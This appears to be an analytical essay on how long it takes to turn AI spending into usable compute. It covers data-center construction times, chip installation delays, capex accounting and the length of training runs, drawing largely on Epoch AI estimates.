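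Better software can also free chips for research. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half were serving users, a 20% saving in chips would free about 170,000, or more than half the capacity of Colossus 1. Growing demand could quickly use up the freed chips, especially since OpenAI had just cut the price of one of its models by 80%.

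These gains came when researchers got a method to work, so construction schedules would not have predicted their dates. But researchers need chips to find such methods. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used more computing power to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. It estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and has since revised the 2025 figure to about $8 billion. GPT-4.5 may also have contributed directly to GPT-5. Developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and if OpenAI did this, GPT-5 benefited from GPT-4.5's training run, which is not counted in GPT-5's own compute figure.

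Unlike a very large training run, many experiments can run on older chips and in separate data centers, so researchers rarely have to wait for one particular site. More capacity lets them try more ideas, but how soon one of those ideas leads to a better model depends on research and luck. Construction may therefore affect capability through experiments after an irregular delay, which is much harder to measure than the time from a finished cluster to a model trained on it.

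Some of the savings from the new methods could also only be made once. Post-training took little compute to expand because it started so small. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, a post-training budget that starts at 1% of pre-training matches it in eight months, and from then on any large increase in post-training requires a large increase in the whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that such rapid growth could not last much more than a year, and that OpenAI would return to larger training runs with GPT-6, which it did.

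## The view that delays lengthen as clusters grow

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that the delay gets longer as clusters get bigger, whereas arguments over how much the delay explains usually assume that it stays about the same length. Edelman and Ho's best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year. If they are right, computing power will grow more slowly even while developers still want more of it. They expect AI progress to slow as well, because capability has followed computing power closely and researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

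### Why a bigger cluster would take longer

A developer that keeps expanding eventually needs things that take longer to get than chips. Edelman and Ho estimated how long each one takes to get and how much a developer must be spending on computing power before the delay matters.

| Investment in computing power | What the developer waits for | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | About 0 years |
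| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of purchased chips | About 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each estimate comes from a few examples. Meta waited six months for 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. New equipment for a chip factory takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and TSMC expected to spend about three years building its factory in Arizona, not counting permits. The largest US power plants have taken two to six years, but Edelman and Ho chose the low end because they thought demand from AI would clear some of the obstacles. Their table gives two to three years for very large data centers, while their text gives one to three.

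The table supports the rule of one year per tenfold increase in spending. If renting counts as $30 million and each range as its midpoint, a straight line through the six rows rises by almost exactly one year per tenfold increase. Much of the slope comes from the row for the new chip factory, at a scale about 20 times what OpenAI's computing power was worth at the time. Without that row, the line rises by about nine months per tenfold increase. Edelman and Ho start with "around a year" and later write that the increase could plausibly be four months instead of eight.

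Edelman and Ho count lead time up to a model's deployment, but the waits in their table end when the developer has the computing power, so they leave out training, testing and release. If those steps take about the same time at every scale, the rule still holds, but every total in the table is too short by that amount.

Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for a limited increase in computing power, perhaps tenfold, and look at the returns before paying for another. A longer wait for each cluster therefore delays approval of the next. A developer could avoid these repeated delays by ordering a thousand times more computing power at once, but Edelman and Ho think investors would refuse to fund it because nobody knows how much the resulting models would earn. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousand times as much would cost around $10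 trillion. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

### How much growth would slow

If a developer's planned projects grow by p powers of ten a year, a project planned t years from now will be pt powers of ten larger than one planned today. If each power of ten adds a year to the time a project takes, the later project will take pt years longer and finish t + pt years after today's. Delivered computing power therefore grows by pt powers of ten in (1 + p)t years, or p/(1 + p) powers of ten a year.

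Edelman and Ho put OpenAI's growth at 2.2 times a year, based on the rise in its spending on computing power from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. That makes p about 0.34. Delivered computing power would then grow by 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25 powers of ten a year, which is about 1.8 times.

This slowdown is too small to produce their best-known result. They estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power and would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030 on the existing trend, but only around 2035 with longer lead times. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 powers of ten. Growth of 2.2 times a year covers that in 5.3 years, by about the end of 2030. Adding a single delay of 1.8 years moves the date to 2032 or 2033, rather than 2035.

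The date when OpenAI reaches a trillion dollars moves from 2030 to 2035 only if the delays accumulate, as Edelman and Ho say they do. If OpenAI expands 2.2-fold at a time and waits for each expansion to finish before starting the next, the first takes 0.34 years longer than it would today, the second 0.68 years longer, and the fifth 1.7 years longer. Over five expansions, the delays add up to 5.1 years. With tenfold expansions, OpenAI would wait only twice, for 1 and 1.8 years, and would reach a trillion dollars around the end of 2033. The 2035 date therefore depends on frequent waits as well as long projects.

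| Extra delay per tenfold increase | Yearly growth with a single delay | Trillion-dollar date with a single delay | Trillion-dollar date with five accumulating delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8 times | 1.8 years later | 5.1 years later |
| 8 months | 1.9 times | 1.2 years later | 3.4 years later |
| 4 months | 2.0 times | 0.6 years later | 1.7 years later |

This view depends more on whether developers wait between expansions than on whether the right figure is 8 or 12 months. Edelman and Ho acknowledge that investors may not need to wait if they can predict returns using better benchmarks or better theories of how computing power translates into revenue. Construction may also become faster. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, a government could pay for a crash program, and robots might eventually speed up the work. Edelman and Ho doubt that any of this would prevent a slowdown.

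They also limited the claim to a company's total computing power. A developer could keep increasing the size of its training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of that power. Models released in 2026 are therefore a poor test of the argument, and the clusters are a better one.

### The largest sites since 2024

Epoch AI has tracked which data center has the most computing power since Colossus 1 started up in 2024. The table leaves out one small record from February 2026.

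| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon for Anthropic, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | Amazon for Anthropic, New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | Amazon for Anthropic, New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
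| June 2026 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 1,110,000 |
| November 2026 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the record had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling about every seven months. The estimates behind this calculation are uncertain, and when Epoch AI varied them at random, the annual factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1.

These figures show no sign of a slowdown. The record tripled in the ten months to June 2025 and grew by a factor of 3.7 in the following twelve, nearly the same yearly rate. The latest estimate for Colossus 2 is slightly above the 1.4 million the trend implies for November 2026. OpenAI's total computing power, which is closer to what Edelman and Ho had in mind, grew faster in 2025 than in 2024.

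Yet lead times may have grown much as proponents of this view predicted. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site passed 1.1 million H100-equivalents about 15 months after crews began to clear the land. That is eleven times the computing power that xAI installed at Colossus 1 in 122 days, and it took almost a year longer. Two sites can't establish a rule, but the same company built both and was in a hurry each time.

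The size of the largest cluster can keep growing despite longer lead times if companies plan each new cluster to be much bigger than the last. For delivered computing power to grow by g powers of ten a year, planned computing power has to grow by g/(1 − g) powers of ten a year. If delivered computing power grows 3.3 times a year, g is 0.52, so planned computing power would have to grow about twelvefold a year. Something like this happened in 2024 and early 2025. xAI started Colossus 1 around May 2024, and within ten months crews were clearing land for Colossus 2 and for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to hold 18 times as many H100-equivalents as Colossus 1 did at first, and Hyperion 41 times as many, although the owners may have planned something smaller when they began.

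The companies did not wait for returns in the way Edelman and Ho expected. Land clearing at Colossus 2 began the same month Colossus 1 reached 200,000 H100-equivalents, before xAI could have known what the enlarged cluster would earn. Lenders have also funded data centers for Anthropic before construction began, and in August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That could change. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. From then on, they would have to borrow more or spend their savings, and lenders might want to see results first.

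Planned sites also can't keep growing twelvefold a year. Two more such years after Hyperion would produce a site with about 600 million H100-equivalents, roughly 30 times as many as manufacturers had sold in total by the end of 2025. If the rule of one year per tenfold increase is right, the record cluster size has to grow more slowly once builders finish the current very large sites.

### The sites planned for 2027 and 2028

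In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when Google's Goodnight site would reach 2 million H100-equivalents. It expected the size of the largest site to return to its trend around the end of 2027, when a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the developer QTS, would reach 3.5 million and then Hyperion would reach 3.7 million.

Colossus 2 has grown by a third since June, and Epoch AI projects 1.8 million H100-equivalents there by February 2027, so the pause now looks shorter. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records an October 30, 2026 cut in the projection for Cedar Rapids, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. More of the expected return to trend now depends on Hyperion.

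Forecasts for Hyperion have moved earlier. In 2025 Meta planned to have 2 gigawatts there by 2030, according to ETCentric's *Meta Power Play Includes Data Centers of Up to 5 Gigawatts*. Edelman and Ho used Hyperion as an example of a long project, with more than 1.5 gigawatts expected in late 2029 or 2030 and a lead time of four to five years. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the first phase in January 2028, and Epoch AI has kept that date since. Its *Meta Hyperion* describes this phase as having 1.6 gigawatts for computing equipment and 4.1 million H100-equivalents, at a cost of $61.8 billion. In April 2026 two of the buildings had finished roofs and much of their cooling equipment.

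If the date holds, Hyperion's first phase will have taken three years from land clearing, not four to five. A line through Edelman and Ho's table gives about the same, 3.1 years for $61.8 billion, so their general rule fits Hyperion better than their own example did. The rule fits Colossus 2 badly, giving almost three years for a site that reached an estimated $35.8 billion in 15 months. By the rule, the difference in cost between the two sites should add only about three months, but the actual difference is close to two years. At this scale, then, the choice of builder matters more than the size of the cluster.

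Hyperion's completion date depends on how much of the site one counts. In July 2026 Meta raised its planned investment from $10 billion to $50 billion (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*). *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, gives 2036 as the expected completion date for the whole project. Epoch AI has found no firm evidence yet that the Louisiana site alone will reach 5 gigawatts. Counting the full 5 gigawatts as the project would give a lead time of about twelve years, but Meta could have been training models there for eight of those years.

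The outlook for electric power is less favorable than for computing power. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site had doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Of the five future records it identified, those at New Carlisle in late 2026 and Colossus 2 in early 2027 are roughly on trend, but the three due in 2028 would have only about half the power expected from the trend. Until then, the record would grow just 1.5-fold a year.

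This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the slowdown that Edelman and Ho predicted, but Epoch AI calls it weak evidence at most. The trend is based on only six past records, and the list of future sites is probably incomplete because a builder as fast as xAI could start in 2027 and still finish in 2028.

Better chips will make up for part of any shortfall in electrical power, because a building that opens later can hold newer ones. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Hyperion, compared with 1,200 at Colossus 2 today. Hyperion would therefore have about four-fifths of the computing capacity that the trend predicts for January 2028, despite having only half the electrical power.

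Planned dates also tend to slip. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five sites would pass one gigawatt of total power, including cooling. Its current data mostly cover the power for computing equipment, but adding its usual allowance for cooling and other overhead (20% for the big cloud companies, 40% for others) gives a rough total to compare with the forecasts.

| Site | Forecast date for one gigawatt | Result |
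|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | By March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | By June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | About 0.8 gigawatts in November 2026 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | About 0.8 gigawatts in November 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

All five were late, three by two to four months and the other two by at least six. Some of this apparent delay may be estimation error, since Epoch AI expects one date in five to be wrong by more than six months. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has slipped further. Epoch AI expected it to be complete by September 2027, but its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives the second quarter of 2028. If the next two years go like the last one, the forecasts for 2028 are probably too early as well.

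### Power, equipment and permits in 2026

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted up to 11 gigawatts of data-center capacity that developers had promised for 2026 but showed no sign of building, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Another 5 gigawatts were under construction. A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so the 11 gigawatts could come online in 2026 only if construction sped up dramatically. The obstacles included limited power, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition.

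Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports a similar July estimate by the energy firm Currence, which expected 30% to 50% of the year's large new capacity to be late. This may not be independent evidence, because Currence gives the same figures that Sightline gave five months earlier, with 5 gigawatts under construction and 11 without visible progress. Currence's figures for 2025 are more useful because they describe what happened. More than a quarter of the capacity due that year was late.

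SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, rejects the claim that half of the capacity due in 2026 is in trouble. By its count, the two largest cloud companies alone are building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. It thinks Sightline tracked mainly large, publicly announced projects, many of them speculative and run by inexperienced developers. If so, the surveys are weak evidence about New Carlisle or Abilene, and a developer like OpenAI or Anthropic may lose nothing when a speculative project fails.

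The property firm CBRE found that North American data-center capacity under construction fell by nearly 6% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, the first sign of a slowdown in six years, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Completed supply grew by 36%, so part of the decline could be due to builders finishing projects. Developers also continued to propose large sites. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) lists 84 new proposals for sites of more than 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026.

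The most sweeping permitting delay came from Texas, where the governor ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection before it could go ahead. BloombergNEF, an energy research group, estimated that the audit put nearly 50 gigawatts at risk, about a fifth of planned US capacity, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*. An audit like this slows the whole industry, small data centers as well as large ones, whereas Edelman and Ho claim that each increase in size adds to the wait.

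Size matters more for power, because a very large site may need more than the local grid can spare. By Currence's count, fewer than 10% of announced projects plan to generate some or all of their own power, but they account for nearly half of the announced capacity. Edelman and Ho allowed two to three years for a large power plant. xAI avoided much of that wait, and started using its chips sooner, by running Colossus 2 on gas turbines. It put them just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval faster there. In Memphis it has begun to remove 69 turbines it installed without permits, and it still plans to build a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant.

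## How long construction and chip installation take

Sequoia Capital assumed that a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, while Alderson assumed that a new chip could be running in as little as a month. Much of the disagreement about how far capability lags spending comes from the difference between these two figures. Outsiders can now check both, because satellites photograph the construction sites and CoreWeave has disclosed how long its chips take to install.

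### From cleared land to one gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that large US data centers would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power. The range covers only those of the 13 sites then in its database that were expected to reach a gigawatt. None had done so yet, so all the durations depended on forecasts. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, which actually took 15 to 16 months.

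Enough buildings have opened since then to calculate how long some sites actually took. The table uses dates from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, and for Colossus 2 mainly from Epoch AI's list of the largest sites. The gigawatt includes power for cooling and other overhead. The table gives a range for Colossus 2 because it reached a gigawatt either in June 2026 or at the start of July.

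| Site | Land clearing to first operation | First operation to one gigawatt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 8 months | 7 to 8 months | 15 to 16 months |
| New Carlisle | 16 months | 9 months | 25 months |
| Stargate Abilene | 16 months | 13 months | 29 months |
| Amazon Madison | 21 months | Not planned | |

A gigawatt site can take two years or less to build, according to a 2025 Epoch AI newsletter. So far only Colossus 2 has reached a gigawatt that quickly. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts there in about two years but needed about five months more, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

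A first working building comes much sooner, within two years at all four sites. But "first operation" meant one building with 127,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene and seven buildings with 300,000 in total at New Carlisle. Epoch AI gives all seven the same starting date, so the first of them may have been running earlier.

### Dating a building from above

Epoch AI looks for three dates at each site: the start of land clearing or construction, the first sign that a building is running, and the point where the site passes one gigawatt. The start is the easiest to establish because low-resolution satellite images, which arrive about every three days, weather permitting, can show bare earth and new roofs. Images sharp enough to show generators and cooling fans are much rarer. By the summer of 2026, Epoch AI had five such images of Abilene and three of the Madison site.

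Satellite images can't show whether the chips inside a building are running, so Epoch AI uses company statements and official documents where it can find them. Otherwise, it assumes that a building starts up 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior and to install and connect the racks of chips. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI waits for evidence that it has arrived.

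Recent buildings suggest that 150 days is too short an estimate of the time from roof to operation. Building 11 at New Carlisle had a roof in May 2025, but Epoch AI did not count it as running until late December, more than seven months later. The gap was about nine months for Buildings 17 and 18. These figures are outside observers' estimates.

Abilene provides better evidence because Oracle, which owns the chips, has said how much was running. Building 4 had a roof by late September 2025. Almost seven months later, on April 22, 2026, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational at the site, only enough for Buildings 1 and 2. Epoch AI then pushed back its estimated start dates for Buildings 3 and 4 from April 1 to late May, and for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

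Even the new date for Buildings 3 and 4 may be too early. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an article by Cleanview, which also tracks these sites by satellite, cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that the two buildings were not yet online in June. By September 10, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to OpenAI.

Epoch AI dated the first five buildings at Madison with the 150-day rule, but it now allows nine months from roof to operation for the next two. If the first five also took nine months, they began operating in October 2025 instead of June, and the 21 months in the table become 25. The first operating dates at the other two sites with long histories are more certain. Crusoe announced at the end of September 2025 that Abilene's first phase was live, and Amazon was already offering The New York Times a tour of New Carlisle in June 2025.

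Some of the later dates are also partly based on earlier ones. Epoch AI chose May 2026 for Abilene's Buildings 3 and 4 partly because that would give them the same 16 months as Building 1. It also projects the last 14 buildings at New Carlisle from the 22 months the first 16 needed after reaching a similar stage. Counting these dates as new measurements makes construction times look more uniform than they are.

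The date of the first gigawatt is also uncertain because it depends on an estimate of power. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling units outside a building to estimate how much power the equipment inside can draw. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI treated the units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

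When a data center is built in phases, an error in its estimated power can greatly change the date it appears to reach a gigawatt. New Carlisle has an estimated 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, and Epoch AI expects no further increase there until March 2028. If the true figure were lower by a factor of 1.4, the site would not reach a gigawatt until 2028. An error that large seems unlikely, since Cleanview's own satellite analysis also has New Carlisle passing a gigawatt in March 2026.

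Epoch AI's choice of sites probably makes construction look faster and more reliable than it is. Its database includes a planned data center only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so it leaves out projects that stall before then. The database has grown to 99 sites, which Epoch AI estimates hold 46% of the world's deployed AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

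### When construction starts

Sources can agree on when a data center opened but disagree on how long it took to build, because they count from different starting events. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI counts from February 2024, when crews began clearing the land, and gets 16 months for the same seven buildings. For Abilene, Cleanview counts from September 2024, when the first walls went up, and gets 12 months, while Epoch AI's dates give 16.

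The choice of starting date matters even more when a company converts an older site. Meta began Prometheus as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched it to AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Counting from 2017 instead of 2025 would make its lead time about eight years longer.

Counting from land clearing also omits the time the developer has usually already spent finding a site and a source of power. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for a building's shell in most US markets, the same figure Sequoia used. It also cites the property firm JLL's figure of four years for the average national wait for electric power. A wait of four years is compatible with 16 months of construction only if the developer secured the power earlier or found a way around the grid.

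The Abilene site already had a 200-megawatt substation from 2022, which could power the first two buildings after it was expanded in 2024. Crusoe also applied to build a 360-megawatt gas plant there and got the permit six days later. In Northern Virginia, by contrast, the time needed to get a grid connection rose from two years to as many as seven between 2022 and 2024, according to Cleanview.

Avoiding the grid is expensive. Cleanview estimates that a data center usually costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt without chips, while Crusoe's chief executive has put the figure for his company's sites at $19.2 billion, including the gas plants. Avoiding the grid also doesn't always save time. Equipment problems took the Abilene site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

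Some builders have shortened construction. In the spring of 2025, Meta began installing GPU clusters in large fabric tents before the permanent concrete walls were ready, according to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027*. SynMax also found that the biggest projects finished at least as fast as smaller ones in 2025, and that forecasts that still add time for size are about five months too long. This is evidence against the claim in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that bigger projects take longer, although SynMax has a commercial interest in telling customers that their old models are wrong.

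A customer with enough money can rent computing power instead of waiting to build its own. SemiAnalysis reports in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* that SpaceX sells large amounts of computing power with a lead time of three to five months, and expects it to charge $30 million to $50 million per megawatt per year. At $50 million, SpaceX would recover Epoch AI's estimated cost of $38 million per megawatt in about nine months.

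### From delivered chips to working chips

Installing chips takes much less time than constructing the buildings that house them. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and that by late 2025 this had fallen to "within weeks". The first building at Abilene also took about three months. Oracle started delivering racks in June 2025, and the building, with about 50,000 chips, was fully running by late September. Most of those chips would have waited less than three months, because they arrived after the first ones.

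Even a short delay between a chip's sale and its first use leaves many chips idle, because the industry is growing so fast. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running by then if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. Up to 40% of all the AI computing power ever sold could therefore have been not yet in use at the end of 2025, all of it from chips sold in the second half of the year.

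A simple growth calculation gives nearly the same result. If the world's stock tripled at a steady rate during 2025, a stock of 20 million would have been about 18 million one month earlier, 15 million (20/3^(1/4)) one quarter earlier and 11.5 million (20/3^(1/2)) two quarters earlier.

If every company matched CoreWeave's speed, cutting the delay from three months to one, about 3 million more H100-equivalents would be in operation without anyone buying more chips. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together had at the end of 2025. The gain would happen only once, because after the delay falls to a few weeks, there is little left to cut and operational capacity can only grow as fast as sales.

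The industry as a whole may be slower. Installing AI chips is CoreWeave's main business, and it measures the time from when the hardware arrives. Nvidia may record a sale earlier, when it sells chips to a manufacturer that still has to build them into servers. The delay from sale to operation then includes assembly and shipping as well as installation. Chips can also arrive before a data hall has power. Epoch AI assumes one quarter from sale to deployment in its estimates, which is reasonable but based on very few disclosures.

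The sales dates are approximate because Nvidia's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters. Epoch AI spreads each financial quarter's sales evenly over that quarter, then reassigns them to calendar quarters. When sales are rising, this dates some of them slightly too early, but the error is small compared with the difference between a one-quarter and a two-quarter delay.

### When the money appears in the accounts

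The same chip can appear in company accounts at three different times. Suppose Nvidia records revenue when it sells a chip to a server manufacturer in November, a cloud company records capex when it receives the finished server in January, and rental revenue begins when a customer starts renting the server in April. The delay between investment and rental is five months when measured from Nvidia's sale, but three months when measured from the cloud company's capex.

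A company that owns its data center records capex throughout construction, so a rise in capex can come entirely from sites where no chips have arrived. Until the building is ready for use, accountants classify its cost as construction in progress and do not depreciate it. Depreciation starts close to the date of operation, so it tracks working capacity better than capex does, but it spreads the cost of each asset over many years.

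A company that leases the same building reports the spending much later. It adds the lease to its balance sheet when the landlord makes the building available. Until then, investors can learn about the lease only from a note on future commitments. In mid-2026, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun. It will include each finance lease in capex all at once when the lease begins. It will never include the operating leases in capex, even though the landlords may have been spending on construction for more than a year.

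Some charts use cash capex, which counts what a company pays for property and equipment but not assets it acquires through leases. A switch from owning to leasing can therefore make investment appear to slow even if data-center construction continues at the same pace.

### The average delay of a dollar

Chips and buildings have such different delays that no single lag fits all capex, but a weighted average shows roughly how long after the spending the computing power arrives. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt, or 68% of the total, and construction costs the other $12 billion. An earlier version of the model used $30 billion and $14 billion, which gives the same share. Microsoft spent a similar share of its capex, two thirds, on short-lived assets in the June quarter of 2026.

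Suppose that servers start running three months after the company records the spending, and that a building takes 16 months from land clearing to first operation. If the company spends the construction money evenly over those 16 months, it spends that money an average of 8 months before the building opens. With weights of 26 for servers and 12 for construction, the average lag from spending to operation is (26 × 3 + 12 × 8)/38, or about 4.6 months.

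The fast case in the table uses one month for chips and 8 months for construction, the time Colossus 2 took to start running. The slow case uses six months for chips and 3.6 years for construction, the top of Epoch AI's 2025 range for reaching a full gigawatt.

| Case | Delay for chips | Average delay for construction spending | Average delay for all capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 month | 4 months | 2 months |
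| Middle | 3 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| Slow | 6 months | 22 months | 11 months |

Even in the slow case, the average is under a year, because most of the money goes on servers, which the company buys near the end, and the construction money is spent gradually. Using Crusoe's construction cost of $19.2 billion instead of $12 billion raises the middle case only from 4.6 to 5.1 months.

Growth also lengthens the delay slightly, because a company that builds more every year is paying for future buildings larger than the ones it is about to open. If the amount of new capacity grows by 70% a year, construction makes up 37% of current capex instead of 32%, and the average delay rises to 5.2 months.

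The average lag is a poor guide to the lag for any particular dollar. In the middle case, shifting a whole capex chart five months later would date the chips' start two months too late and the payoff from the first construction dollars 11 months too early. The calculation also leaves out anything a company spends before land clearing, such as deposits on turbines, which may come years before the first working chip.

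The average delay can change with who owns the building, even if construction takes just as long. If a company buys its chips but rents the building under an operating lease, its capex includes only the chips, and the average delay in the middle case falls from 4.6 months to 3. Microsoft's shift towards operating leases should have this effect on its accounts.

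## How long training and release take

The averages above only cover the time until the chips start working. The developer must then train a model, test it and decide who can use it, and people also disagree about how long that takes. Alderson allowed at least six months from a working chip to the end of training, and Nesov assumed three months for the pre-training of Claude Mythos 5, but neither had measured the time.

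### Why runs last months and not years

Training runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 1.5. Its sample has 38 models, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

Training runs can't lengthen indefinitely, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and better methods. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) consider a developer with a fixed budget that wants the best model it can get by a fixed date. If it waits to start, it can buy faster chips for the same money and use methods discovered in the meantime, but it has less time to train.

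Suppose chips and methods together improve by a factor of e^g each year. A run that starts L years before the deadline then achieves an amount of training proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. In Epoch AI's newer estimates, each year a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power, and better methods make the same computing power worth three times as much. Together they give a factor of 4.05 a year, so g is 1.40 and the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. The table applies the same formula to other lengths.

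| Length of run | Training achieved, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A developer loses little by training for six months or a year, but a two-year run achieves less than half as much as a run that starts 15 months later. Epoch AI's 90% range for the best length of a training run is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

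The best length for a training run depends on what the developer expects to improve. In the original calculations, it ranged from 6.5 months if chips, methods and budgets all improve to 3.6 years if only chips do. Growing budgets shorten the best run because a developer that starts later has more money to spend. But the developer wouldn't need to wait for that money if it could add new chips to a run in progress. Epoch AI now thinks this is possible with some engineering work, so it leaves budget growth out of its 8.6-month figure.

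*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compares the theory with 95 past runs and concludes that developers did not plan according to it. The average run used a chip that was 2.5 years old, although the best available offered about twice the computing power per dollar. New chips arrive only every year or two, so a developer that waits a few months often gains nothing. A developer can also use its chips for other work after the run, a possibility the theory doesn't include. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which is consistent with most versions of the limit but doesn't confirm the reasoning behind them.

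The objection about chips matters less for the newer estimate because it depends mostly on methods. Even if better chips gave no reason to wait, a threefold yearly improvement in methods would make the best length for a run about 11 months. The objection about other uses implies shorter runs, because a developer with plenty of other work for its chips can put more of them on one run and finish sooner. In a reply, a researcher at Epoch AI wrote that developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

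If Epoch AI's trend continues, the largest training runs will last 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, developers would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate. If compute grows fivefold a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, it would grow only about 3.6-fold a year without that contribution.

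### A run that anyone could follow

If the trend has held, the largest models coming out in December 2026 trained for about seven and a half months. This is hard to check because leading developers mostly keep the start dates of their training runs private. The recent runs with known lengths are much shorter, but they also produced much smaller models. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* reports that pre-training took 33 days, not counting post-training or extending how much text the model can handle at once.

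The best-documented training run is by Marin, a project of the non-profit Open Athena. Marin publishes its code, data and training logs as it works, so anyone could follow the run live and compare the result with the score the team had predicted. The model has 535 billion parameters, uses 23 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/500 of Nesov's estimate for Mythos 5.

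Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the run on September 2 and said pre-training would finish on December 1. The team finished it on November 5, 26 days early, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026).

Most of those 26 days were slack in the announced date. On September 3, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the run had started "a couple weeks ago", or around August 20. The run therefore took about 11 weeks, close to the 80 days the team had planned. Counting from the announcement gives only 64 days.

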